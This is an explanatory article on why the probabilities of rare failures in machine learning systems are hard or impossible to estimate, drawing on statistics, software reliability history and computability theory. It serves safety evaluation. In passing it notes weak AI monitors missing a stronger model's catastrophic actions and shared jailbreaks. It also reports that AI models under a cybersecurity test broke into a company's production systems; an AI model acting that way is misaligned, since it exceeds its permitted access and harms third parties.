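# Computability limits on estimating rare-event probabilities for machine learning robustness

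## What a claim about a rare failure says

A machine learning system gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, so developers judge it mostly by trying it on a sample of inputs and counting the mistakes. This works well for common mistakes but badly for a failure that happens once in a hundred million uses, because the sample will almost certainly not contain one. Robustness research studies how such systems behave on unusual or hostile inputs, and one of its aims is to estimate the probability of these rare failures. Results from three older fields place limits on such estimates. Statistics covers what a sample can show, complexity theory covers how long a calculation must take, and computability theory covers which quantities an algorithm can calculate at all.

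### The system, its inputs and the failure detector

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set the problem out with three objects. The system M takes an input x and returns an output M(x). The input distribution D fixes how likely each input is. The failure detector C looks at an output and returns 1 if it counts as a failure and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is then

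p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a research note from the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of an AI engineering assistant, M. The input x is a project description, M(x) is the action the assistant suggests, and C indicates whether that action would cause large-scale harm.

A value of p is meaningful only once M, D and C are fixed, and C deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Some detectors are very simple. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods that generate examples of rare behaviour, uses text patterns, so a response counts as a hit if it contains, say, a profane word or a Chinese character. Wu and Hilton point out that a detector can also be another AI model. For example, to count buggy code as a failure, one can give M's code to a second language model, ask whether it contains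 bugs, and record whether the reply ends in "YES". This definition is formal, but p then measures how often the second model answers "YES", whether or not the code has bugs. The Alignment Research Center expects a weaker model checking a stronger one to miss some catastrophic actions and flag some harmless ones. False alarms become a serious problem as real failures become rarer. If C wrongly flags one harmless output in a million, and real failures occur once in a hundred million inputs, about 99 in every 100 flagged outputs are harmless.

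Chat models pick their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful answer another. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always took the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that one fixed request produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. The notation above covers this case if x includes the random draws, and p is then the average elicitation probability over requests drawn from D.

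### Small probabilities and many uses

Suppose that one prompt in a hundred million leads a chat model to comply with a request it should refuse, so that p = 10^-8. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses this case to show that testing can miss failures that occur in deployment. A million test prompts would probably include none that cause this failure, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred.

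The expected number of failures in N uses is Np. The chance of at least one failure is a different quantity. If the inputs are independent draws from D, each use goes well with probability 1 - p and all N go well with probability (1 - p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 - (1 - p)^N.

For small p this is very nearly 1 - e^(-Np). With p = 10^-8 it gives the following.

| Uses (N) | Expected failures (Np) | Chance of at least one |
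|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 100 million | 1 | about 63% |
| 1 billion | 10 | above 99.99% |
| 10 billion | 100 | certain for practical purposes |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. Angell and colleagues describe a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and they equate the chance of at least one harmful output with Np, which is 1. Np is the average number of harmful outputs per day. It approximates the chance of at least one only when it is well below 1, and in this example about 37% of days would pass without any harmful output.

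ChatGPT reaches ten billion uses in about four days at the rate OpenAI (2025) reported, which was more than 2.5 billion messages a day. It probably takes less time now, because the company counted over half a billion active users then and claimed more than a billion a year later, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Evaluation sets, by contrast, typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues note.

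The difference in scale alone can cause a failure to be missed in testing and then occur in use, even if test inputs and real inputs look exactly alike. The Alignment Research Center points out that if a system behaves catastrophically with a small constant probability, that probability can be low enough that nothing happens during training but high enough that something eventually happens in use, because the system spends longer in use. The formula also assumes that real inputs keep coming from D, which may not be true. Users who find a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) share it, and failures then occur much faster than predicted by Np.

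How small p has to be depends on how much harm a failure does. The Alignment Research Center reserves the word "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, and does not use it for a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. Xun and colleagues describe a recent case in which even one occurrence was harmful. OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

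### Additive and relative error

An estimate q of p has additive error e if it is within e of p. A relative error bound instead requires q to be within a stated factor of p, such as between p/2 and 2p. The choice between them hardly matters when p is near one half, but it matters a great deal when p is very small.

If one system has p = 10^-10 and another has p = 10^-20, estimating both as zero gives an additive error of at most 10^-10. Over ten billion uses, though, the first system has a 63% chance of failing at least once, while the second has a chance of about one in ten billion. Random testing will rarely distinguish the two systems when p is far below 1/n for both, because, as Wu and Hilton explain, the average of C over n test inputs is then almost always 0.

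They therefore score estimates by a formula that depends only on the ratio of p to q, the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/q - ln(p/q) - 1.

Under the ratio-based loss, where lower is better and 0 is perfect, an estimate of 10^-20 for a true probability of 10^-10 scores about ten billion. The opposite mistake, an estimate of 10^-10 for a true probability of 10^-20, scores about 22. The loss therefore penalizes underestimates far more than overestimates, which seems appropriate for safety. Squared error, the more usual measure, is about 10^-20 in both cases. Jones and colleagues report both the ordinary difference and the difference between logarithms, because the first is informative about large probabilities and the second about small ones.

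The difference between a failure probability of 10^-10 and one of 10^-20 matters partly because a model may be used many times, and partly because inputs in deployment may not follow D. Suppose the deployment distribution gives no input more than K times its probability under D. The failure probability in deployment is then at most Kp. With K = 10^12, a p of 10^-20 guarantees a deployment failure probability of at most 10^-8, while a p of 10^-10 gives a bound of 100, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small. K is then enormous, so p has to be far too small to estimate by sampling before the bound is reassuring.

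Additive error is good enough when e is small compared with 1/N. For example, if p is known to be within 10^-12 of zero, ten billion uses carry at most a 1% chance of failure. Bounding the relative error is a stronger requirement, because an estimate within a fixed factor of p is 0 exactly when p is 0. A method that always produced such an estimate would therefore also determine, for every system, whether failure is possible at all.

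### Why training on the average leaves rare failures in place

A training loss measures how badly a model does on its training examples. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to lower the average loss over the examples.

An input that occurs with probability p contributes p times its loss to the expected loss. Suppose the loss is about 2 on an ordinary input and 1,000 on a failing input, and failing inputs occur with probability 10^-8. The failures then add 0.00001 to an expected loss of about 2. Reducing the loss on ordinary inputs by 0.001% would lower the expected loss by more than removing every failure would. If the developer set the loss for a failure at 100 million, failures would contribute half as much to the expected loss as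 all other inputs combined. But a training set of a million inputs has a 99% chance of containing no failures, in which case this change has no effect on the average loss on the training set, which is what training lowers. This is why, as the Alignment Research Center has remarked, training for average performance can fail to control the probability of rare, harmful events.

One response is to change what training minimises. A regularisation term is a quantity R that a developer adds to the training loss, with a weight λ, to favour models that have some wanted property:

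total loss = training loss + λR.

The oldest regularisation terms are unrelated to failure. A common one is the sum of the squared parameters, which favours models with small parameters. Schwarzer and Niekum use a regularisation term to preserve a model's ordinary behaviour while they train it so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. Regularisation is attractive for rare failures because a developer can often compute the term R without having seen a failure. Whether lowering R also lowers p depends on how closely R tracks failure. The ideal R would be p itself, but p is unknown.

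### Three reasons for not knowing p

The simplest reason is having too few observations. Xun and colleagues sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts so that a behaviour with probability 10^-5 would appear about 500 times, enough to keep the typical relative error of the estimate below 5%. This was feasible because they used a very small model and cut its responses off at 50 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The same precision at 10^-8 would require 50 billion responses to each prompt. If D is the stream of requests that real users will send next year, some of the observations cannot be collected yet, however much computing is available.

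A developer may, however, have M, D and C written out in full. If the set of inputs is finite, the developer can in principle calculate p exactly, without sampling, by running M on every input, applying C, and adding up the probabilities of the inputs that fail. In practice this takes too long. Wu and Hilton's models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so there are around 10^140 possible inputs of just 30 tokens. A better method might avoid going through them all, but the Alignment Research Center notes that accurate estimation is at least NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as a large family of search problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. The Center still hopes for estimates good enough to reveal a system that causes harm deliberately, which is a less ambitious goal than accuracy on every possible system.

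In some cases, no general algorithm for calculating p exists. This can happen when M or C may run without a time limit, as when M writes programs and a failure is a program that never stops. A general method for calculating p would then have to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. No algorithm can do this correctly for all programs. If a language model has a fixed maximum input and output length, its p is computable however large the model is, though calculating it may take an impractical amount of computation.

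Calling a failure probability "unknowable" conflates these obstacles, which have different remedies. More testing helps when there are too few observations. A faster computer or a better algorithm may help when the computation takes too long. When no algorithm exists, the only option is to solve an easier problem, for instance by limiting the running time or settling for a bound on p.

Two questions remain about any particular system. The first is whether anyone can find p, at least to within a useful bound. The second is whether training can lower p when nobody knows its value. The answers can differ. A model that refuses every request has practically zero probability of giving a harmful answer, which is clear without any estimate, but nobody would use it. The second question is therefore only interesting for training that keeps the system useful. Wu and Hilton connect the two questions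 by proposing to train a model to lower an estimate of p. With some estimation methods, this amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model fail and train on them. With others, it would be a new kind of training, and its usefulness would depend on whether the estimate stays close to p as training lowers the estimate.

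## What failure-free tests can show

Suppose a developer draws n inputs independently from D, runs the system on each, and sees no failure. This does not show that p is zero, but it does count against large values of p, because a system that fails often would probably have failed at least once. The probability of n clean tests is (1 - p)^n, and it drops to 5% when

(1 - p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 - p) = ln 0.05, which is about -3. For small p, ln(1 - p) is about -p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n tests without a failure, p is therefore below about 3/n at 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

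The 95% means that, whatever the true p is, a tester who follows the rule will wrongly claim that p is below 3/n at most 5% of the time. The probability that p is below 3/n for a particular system may differ from 95%, because it also depends on how plausible different values of p were before the test. Higher confidence raises the bound only moderately, to 4.6/n for 99% and 6.9/n for 99.9%.

Showing that a failure probability p is very small takes many failure-free tests. At 95% confidence, a million such tests put p below about 3 × 10^-6, which still allows 30,000 failures on average in ten billion uses. Showing that p is below 10^-9 takes about three billion failure-free tests, and even then ten billion uses could produce up to ten failures on average. For N uses to carry at most a 5% chance of any failure, p has to be below about 0.051/N. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 58N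 failure-free tests, or 58 tests for every use.

Testers can easily break the conditions of the rule. If a failure depends on the template, a million prompts made by rewording a thousand templates may amount to little more than a thousand tests, and a thousand tests without a failure only put p below 0.3%. If the failure detector misses half of the harmful outputs, the bound on the true rate of harm doubles to 6/n. The count also restarts whenever the developer changes the system, because the earlier results are for a different M.

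Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) met this limit in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with a simulated humanoid trained to stand without falling. A typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a 95% chance of seeing even one fall required over 300,000 episodes, more than the researchers had used to train it. They also compared 50 versions of the agent from different points in training. Under random testing, 36 never fell, so the results gave no basis for choosing among them. The researchers then ran 160,000 episodes on every version to measure the true failure rates, and two versions still never fell. They assigned these two a failure probability of 1/160,000 instead of zero, but the rule of three allows a value up to three times as high.

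### Why a better statistic does not help

A more sophisticated analysis cannot extract much more from a clean record if the tester sees only whether each test failed. Compare a perfect system, with p = 0, and a flawed one, with p = 10^-9. The perfect system always passes a million tests, and the flawed one passes them all with probability

(1 - 10^-9)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.999.

When the perfect system and the flawed one both pass every test, the tester has the same record for each, and any formula applied to that record gives the same answer. A procedure that approves the perfect system 95% of the time must therefore approve the flawed one at least 94.9% of the time. This also limits estimation. An estimate with bounded relative error must be exactly 0 for the perfect system and positive for the flawed one, so for at least one of the two systems, any estimator will be wrong roughly half the time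 or more.

No procedure that always approves a system with p = 0 can improve on the rule of three. Such a procedure must approve every system that passes all n tests. A system with failure probability p passes them all with probability (1 - p)^n, so rejecting it at least 95% of the time requires n to be at least about 3/p.

All of this assumes that the tester learns only whether the model passes or fails on random inputs. A list of passes doesn't show how close each test came to failing or what happened inside the model. Random testing also doesn't use any knowledge of which inputs are likely to cause failures. Importance sampling uses that knowledge to draw those inputs more often. Such methods can estimate probabilities far below 1/n, but only by using information that a list of passes doesn't contain.

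### What prior evidence can add

A tester may have evidence about p before the first test, for instance from the system's design or experience with similar systems. Bayesian statistics represents this evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p. It then weights each value by the probability of the test results if that value were correct, which is (1 - p)^n for n failure-free tests.

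The simplest prior is uniform, with every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average of (1 - p)^n over that range is 1/(n + 1). The chance that the next m uses are clean, given n clean tests, is the average of (1 - p)^(n+m) divided by the average of (1 - p)^n, or

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

When m = n, this probability is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. So after a million tests without a failure, the chance that the next million uses are also failure-free is only about one half, and the chance for the next ten billion is about one in ten thousand.

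One could object that a uniform prior is biased against good systems, since it assigns a probability of only one in a billion to p being below 10^-9 before testing starts. Other priors lead to very different conclusions from the same million failure-free tests.

| Prior for p | Chance that p < 10^-9 before testing | Chance after a million clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | one in a billion | 0.1% |
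| Every power of ten from 10^-12 to 1 equally likely | 25% | 52% |
| Half on p = 0, half uniform from 0 to 1 | 50% | 99.9999% |
| Half on p = 0, half on p = 10^-8 | 50% | 50.25% |

The last two priors both give the system an even chance of being perfect and differ only in how often an imperfect system is likely to fail. A clean record is almost conclusive evidence of perfection if an imperfect system would usually fail often, but almost no evidence if it would fail once in a hundred million uses. Tests can rule out large values of p but cannot distinguish 0 from 10^-8, so they leave the tester's opinion about those two values almost unchanged.

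Prior evidence can support a claim about very small p only if it bears on values that small. A mathematical proof that a certain failure cannot happen would qualify. A good record on earlier systems is less useful than it looks, because those systems also had a limited number of tests and uses.

### The case of ultra-reliable software

Aircraft and railway engineers faced this problem long before it arose in machine learning. In 1993 two papers, one of them *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), argued that nobody could demonstrate the reliability these industries wanted from their software. Littlewood and Strigini describe the most common requirement as fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour of flight in civil aircraft, a figure that formally excluded software faults. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft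 would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and the system in question is probably one of many on board.

The other paper, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a 10^-9 chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for 10^10 hours on average before it fails, so a tester with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

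Many researchers had hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models. Programmers test a program until it fails, repair the bug and test again, and the model extrapolates from the lengthening intervals between failures. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to published data on six programs. For one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. If the fitted trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and finding the last of those bugs alone would take 340,000 years. This estimate also depends on the trend continuing far beyond the observed data.

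Littlewood and Strigini explain that repairs bring diminishing returns because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose by a factor of 3.6 between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose by a factor of nearly 12. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only evidence that it hasn't is another long run without failures. This problem is probably worse for machine learning, where the usual repair is further training, which can change the model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the original failure.

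Part of Butler and Finelli's argument does not apply to AI systems. They assumed that test equipment was too expensive for more than about ten copies, but a developer can run a language model on thousands of machines at once. They also found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but process them quickly in tests. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run ten a second, the expected wait for a failure at the required level falls to about 1.3 years. Testing is also feasible for an AI system that makes only a thousand high-stakes decisions, since 58N is then 58,000 tests, but not for a chat model that answers billions of messages. Someone or something must also check every test output, which Butler and Finelli note often takes longer than running the program.

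Littlewood and Strigini also considered combining evidence from test results, growth models, the structure of the design and the quality of the engineering. They concluded that this lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not by enough to solve the problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that a later international safety standard, IEC 61508, recommends statistical testing most strongly for its most demanding safety level, yet also includes a warning that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

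### Average harm can be unbounded

The failure probability counts every failure equally, but a developer may care more about the average harm per use, in which one disaster can outweigh thousands of small mistakes. Sampling alone cannot bound this average. Bahadur and Savage proved in *The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (1956) that no useful confidence interval for a distribution's mean exists without some limit on the distribution's tail.

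Suppose a tester measures the harm in n uses of a system and calculates an upper bound on the average harm, using a method that is supposed to be right at least 95% of the time for every possible system. To keep that guarantee, the method must return an infinite bound at least 95% of the time, even for a harmless system. To prove this, suppose that for some system the method gives a bound no higher than a number B in more than 5% of trials. Now alter the system so that, with a tiny probability ε, a use causes harm of (B + 1)/ε. The average harm is then at least B + 1, but the tests miss the new behaviour entirely with probability (1 - ε)^n, which is as close to 1 as we like if ε is small enough. The method will therefore still give a bound no higher than B in more than 5% of trials, and that bound is now wrong, which contradicts the 95% guarantee.

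A million tests have a 99.9% chance of missing an event with probability 10^-9. If that event causes 10^12 units of harm, it adds 1,000 units to the average harm per use.

Failure-free tests can bound the average harm per use if the harm from any single failure is capped. If the cap is H and uses without a failure cause no harm, n failure-free tests put the average harm below 3H/n at 95% confidence. Uesato and colleagues describe a company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Deployment is worthwhile only if the car crashes less than once per 100 million miles, and by the rule of three it takes 300 million miles without a crash to establish that. Uesato and colleagues instead use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages of bounded quantities, in which the number of samples needed grows with the square of H. The rule of three needs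 fewer samples here because it uses the fact that no failures occurred. In either case, the test results can't establish the cap. A developer might justify one by restricting what the system can do, such as limiting the size of the payments it can authorise.

### When use differs from testing

So far the test inputs and the real inputs have come from the same distribution. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability always depends on its environment: the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. If deployment makes no input more than K times as likely as testing does, then n failure-free tests put the failure probability in deployment below 3K/n, though a developer seldom knows K.

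The testing and deployment distributions can be very similar overall and still have very different failure probabilities. KL divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each input is in deployment than in testing and averages it over deployment inputs. It is zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose failing inputs have a total probability of 10^-12 in testing and 10^-6 in deployment, and the distributions are otherwise alike. The KL divergence is then only about 0.000013, yet the expected number of failures in ten billion uses rises from 0.01 to 10,000. The divergence is small because failing inputs are still rare in deployment, so they contribute little to the average even though they have become a million times likelier. A small KL divergence does guarantee that the difference between the two failure probabilities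 is small, but this is too weak to be useful for rare failures, because the difference can still be many times the failure probability in testing.

Schwarzer and Niekum prove a related result about risk scores, which measure how close a system came to failing on each input. Choose any KL divergence, however small, and any gap g, however large. For every sufficiently large N, there are test and deployment distributions within that divergence for which the score that one input in N exceeds is higher in deployment by at least g. In their construction, a test score exceeds t with probability e^-t, so one test input in N scores above ln N. The deployment scores are the same except that a fraction 2/N of them are higher by ln N + g. At least one deployment input in N then scores above ln N + g, while the KL divergence is at most

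(3/N) ln(1 + 2e^g).

With N equal to a billion and a gap of 100, this is about 3 × 10^-7.

Schwarzer and Niekum note that some estimators may still work at a given deployment size despite the result, and that a sufficiently pessimistic forecast could still be high enough. They add that if high scores are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in testing, the developer can allow for the difference by planning for a deployment ρ times as large. This condition concerns only the tail, so ordinary inputs can differ freely between testing and deployment. But estimating ρ requires examples from the tail, which the developer lacks.

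### Multiplying small probabilities

A tester can try to get below 1/n by breaking a rare failure into more common events, measuring how often each occurs, and multiplying the frequencies. This is valid only if the events are independent. Butler and Finelli examined this idea for software in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote. The system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version has a 10^-5 chance of failing in an hour and the versions fail independently, a given pair fails together with probability 10^-10. But if joint failures actually occur at 10^-7 per hour, a hundred years of testing would probably still show none, and the tester would believe the system is hundreds of times safer than it is.

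Independence was doubtful because different programmers can make the same mistakes. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Such experiments can refute independence when joint failures are fairly common, but they cannot confirm it when joint failures are too rare to observe.

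Prompts to a language model raise the same problem. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely false, extremely pointless and extremely cruel at once, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 test prompts. Multiplying the frequencies, which assumes the properties are independent, gives a probability of 8 × 10^-12, or 0.08 expected failures in ten billion uses. But someone who writes a cruel prompt may be more likely than average to make it false and pointless too. If one cruel prompt in ten has all three properties, the combination has a probability of 2 × 10^-5, and ten billion uses would produce about 200,000 failures. The 10,000 test prompts would still have an 82% chance of containing no such combination. The correlation depends on the people who write the prompts, so even a complete understanding of the model's internal workings might not reveal it. By the rule of three,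 directly confirming a probability as low as 8 × 10^-12 would take about 375 billion test prompts without a single occurrence of the combination.

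## Failure probabilities that no algorithm can compute

The rule of three assumes that every test ends in a pass or a failure, but a test of a system that can run programs without a time limit may never end. If a test is still running after a week, the tester cannot tell from watching it whether it will fail on the eighth day or run forever. The system's complete code does not always help, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will finish.

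### The halting problem

A program halts if it finishes after some number of steps. It is often obvious whether a program halts. One that adds up ten numbers does, and one that prints the same word over and over does not. For other programs, it is harder to tell. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A program that checks these numbers in order and stops at the first exception halts if and only if the conjecture is false.

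The proof that no algorithm can classify all programs goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Suppose such an algorithm, H, exists. Given any program and input, H always finishes and correctly determines whether the program halts on that input. A programmer could then use H to write a program D, which takes the text of a program Q and does the following.

1. D uses H to find out whether Q halts when its input is its own text.
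2. If H answers yes, D enters an endless loop.
3. If H answers no, D halts.

If D halts when run on its own text, H must have output "no", and if D runs forever, H must have output "yes". H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

Running a program that halts will eventually confirm that it does, but no algorithm can recognise every program that never halts. Nor can an algorithm calculate, from a program's length, a waiting time that is always long enough. If it could, running any program for that long would show whether it ever halts, which no algorithm can decide for every program.

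The proof also applies to methods that use random sampling. Suppose a randomised method always finishes and gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3 for every program. An ordinary algorithm could then check all the random choices the method might make and return the more probable answer, which would solve the halting problem without randomness. More generally, if a randomised machine computes a function with any positive probability, an ordinary machine can compute it too. Barmpalias, Cenzer and Porter (2017), in *Random numbers as probabilities of machine behaviour*, trace this result to a 1955 paper.

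### An agent whose failures depend on a program

We can turn the halting problem into a question about failure probabilities by building, for any program P and whole number k, an agent that works as follows.

1. The agent draws k random bits.
2. If any bit is 1, it gives a harmless answer and finishes.
3. If all the bits are 0, it runs P, and if P halts, it prints the word "failure".

The failure detector C only has to look for that word. If P never halts, the agent prints nothing, which does not count as a failure. The probability that all k bits are 0 is 2^-k, so

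p = 2^-k if P halts, and p = 0 if it does not.

No algorithm can tell for every such agent whether p is zero, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. No algorithm can always estimate p to within a fixed factor either, even a factor of a million, because such an estimate is 0 exactly when p is 0.

A small additive error is easier to guarantee when k is large, because an estimate of 0 is always within 2^-k of the truth, which for k = 30 is about 10^-9. But when k = 0, the agent always runs P, so p is 1 if P halts and 0 if it does not. An estimate with an additive error below one half would then be enough to decide whether P halts. No algorithm can decide this for every P, so none can guarantee even this accuracy for every agent.

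The problem remains even if we exclude perfect systems, for which p is exactly 0. Suppose the agent draws 60 random bits and fails at once if all of them are 0. If the first 30 are 0 but the rest are not all 0, it runs P and fails if P halts. Then p is 2^-30 if P halts and 2^-60 if it does not. These values differ by a factor of about a billion, so an estimate within a factor of 10,000 would reveal whether P halts.

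The same argument also works for almost any other kind of failure. Suppose the failure is leaking a password, and the agent runs P silently and sends the password if P halts. Any method that could always tell whether an agent might leak the password would also solve the halting problem. Henry Gordon Rice proved a general version of this in 1951, covering every property of what a program does except those that all programs have or that none have.

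### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Although no algorithm can calculate p for every agent, one algorithm produces lower bounds that converge to it. At stage t, it runs the agent for t steps on every sequence of up to t random bits and notes which runs have failed. A failing run that used j random bits has probability 2^-j, and the algorithm adds these probabilities, counting each run once. The total never decreases and never exceeds p. It converges to p because every failure happens after finitely many steps and random bits. A number that an algorithm can approach this way is called computable from below.

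The lower bounds don't indicate how far they are below the true failure probability. For the agent with k = 30, the bound stays at 0 until P halts and then jumps to 2^-30. If P takes 10^30 steps to halt, the bound will be 0 for as long as anyone could practically run the calculation, just as it would be if P never halted.

Upper bounds that converged to p would solve this problem. The tester could compute upper and lower bounds until they were less than one half apart, and for k = 0 this would show whether P halts. So no algorithm produces upper bounds that converge to p for every agent.

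The situation reverses if the failure is that the agent hangs, or never finishes. A tester can then start from 1 and subtract the probability of each run that finishes, which gives upper bounds that converge to the probability of hanging. But watching a run never proves that the agent has hung, so there is no general method for computing lower bounds that converge.

### How hard the different questions are

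*On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015) classifies questions of this kind for probabilistic programs, which are ordinary programs that can also toss coins. It studies the expected final value of a variable. If the variable is 1 after a failure and 0 otherwise, and runs that never halt count as 0, this expected value is the failure probability p.

Their classification depends partly on what would be possible with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given ordinary program halts. In the table, q is any fraction the tester chooses, and a method can confirm an answer if it eventually gives that answer whenever the answer is correct.

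| Question | What an algorithm can confirm | What it could confirm with a halting oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Is p above q? | Yes, but not no | Both |
| Is p at most q? | No, but not yes | Both |
| Is p strictly below q? | Neither | Yes, but not no |
| Does the program halt with probability 1? | Neither | No, but not yes |
| Is its average running time finite? | Neither | Yes, but not no |
| Is its average running time finite on every input? | Neither | Neither |

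A safety claim usually has the form "p is at most q". The lower bounds will eventually rise above q and refute the claim if it is false, but they will never confirm it if it is true.

The case q = 1 shows most clearly why "strictly below q" is harder than "at most q". Kaminski and Katoen turn an ordinary program Q into one that picks an input at random, giving every input some chance, and runs Q on it. The new program halts with probability 1 exactly when Q halts on all its inputs. With an oracle, a tester could check the inputs one at a time and would eventually find one on which Q never halts, if one exists, but would need infinitely many answers to confirm that none does. Putting k random bits in front of this program gives the same difficulty at a probability of 2^-k.

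Running time matters to anyone planning tests because a program can halt with probability 1 and still take infinitely long on average. Suppose a program starts at 10, adds or subtracts 1 depending on a coin toss, and stops when it reaches 0. It reaches 0 with probability 1, but some runs are so long that the average running time is infinite. No general method can determine in advance whether a system has this property.

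### Chaitin's halting probability

In the examples with k random bits, p is either 0 or 2^-k. Both are computable numbers, meaning that some algorithm can output each to any accuracy. The difficulty is finding out which one p equals. Some single, fixed systems, however, have a failure probability that is not a computable number. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin introduced the best-known example in 1975.

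Imagine an agent that tosses a fair coin repeatedly, reads the results as the bits of a program, runs the program, and fails if it halts. The agent picks any particular program of n bits with probability 2^-n, so its failure probability is

Ω = the sum of 2^-n over all halting programs, where n is the program's length in bits.

The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The agent then knows when it has read a complete program, and the probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1. Chaitin notes in *From Philosophy to Program Size* that the sum would be infinite without this condition.

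Ω contains a great deal of information about which programs halt. Chaitin starts with the simpler observation that the number of programs that halt out of 1,000, which takes only about ten bits to write down, is enough to find out which ones do. One can run them all in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest will never halt.

Tadaki (2009), in *Chaitin Ω numbers and halting problems*, states Chaitin's result that the first n binary digits of Ω are enough to solve the halting problem for all programs of up to n bits. If Ω begins 0.101 in binary, for example, it lies between 0.625 and 0.75. One can run all programs in parallel and add up the probabilities of those that halt until the total reaches 0.625. Any program of three bits or fewer that has not halted by then never will, because it would add at least 0.125 and bring the total to at least 0.75, which is more than Ω. The same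 argument works for n digits, since a program of n bits or fewer adds at least 2^-n.

An algorithm that could compute Ω to any accuracy would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. Chaitin's *The Halting Probability Omega* also shows that calculating n digits of Ω takes a program of about n bits, and that proving what those digits are takes a theory with about n bits of axioms. A fixed set of axioms is therefore enough to prove only finitely many digits.

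An algorithm can still compute lower bounds that converge to Ω, but according to *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics*, the time until the first n digits are correct grows faster than any computable function of n. No algorithm can therefore determine, for every n, how long to run the calculation to get n correct digits.

An uncomputable probability can still be known accurately enough for practical purposes. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* describes how researchers calculated the exact first 64 binary digits of Ω for one particular universal machine, a machine that can run any program. They determined which programs of up to 84 bits halt. Longer programs could still have changed those digits, so the researchers also proved an upper limit on how much all longer programs together could add. The 64 digits fix the probability to within 2^-64, or about 5 × 10^-20, which is far more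 accurate than any safety claim would need.

### Probabilities of other behaviours

Halting is a fairly simple behaviour because a single finite run can show it. Barmpalias and colleagues study behaviours that no finite run can show. One of their machines has access to an endless sequence of random bits and runs a calculation for each of the questions 0, 1, 2 and so on. The calculation may halt with an answer for some questions and not for others. The probability that the machine answers every question is like the probability that an assistant never hangs on any request, however long it stays in use.

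For a universal machine, no algorithm can approach this probability from below or from above. An algorithm with a halting oracle could approach it only from above, with no way to know how close the estimate was. The probability of answering all but finitely many questions is even harder to approximate. That would require a stronger oracle that answers halting questions about machines with a halting oracle, and even then the bounds would converge from one side only.

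Barmpalias and colleagues also find that a more complicated behaviour does not always have a less predictable probability. For example, the probability that a machine's output is a sequence of zeros and ones containing only finitely many zeros is less random than the complexity of that description would suggest. Given the exact halting probability of one universal machine, an algorithm can calculate the halting probability of any other. They show that this fails for the probability that a machine answers every question. For some pairs of universal machines, neither machine's probability is enough to calculate the other's.

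These results concern exact failure probabilities and assume that the machine runs on fair coin tosses. They show that a halting oracle would not be enough to compute the probability of some kinds of failure, but they leave open whether a rough upper bound can be found for a particular system.

### Bounding a probability without computing it

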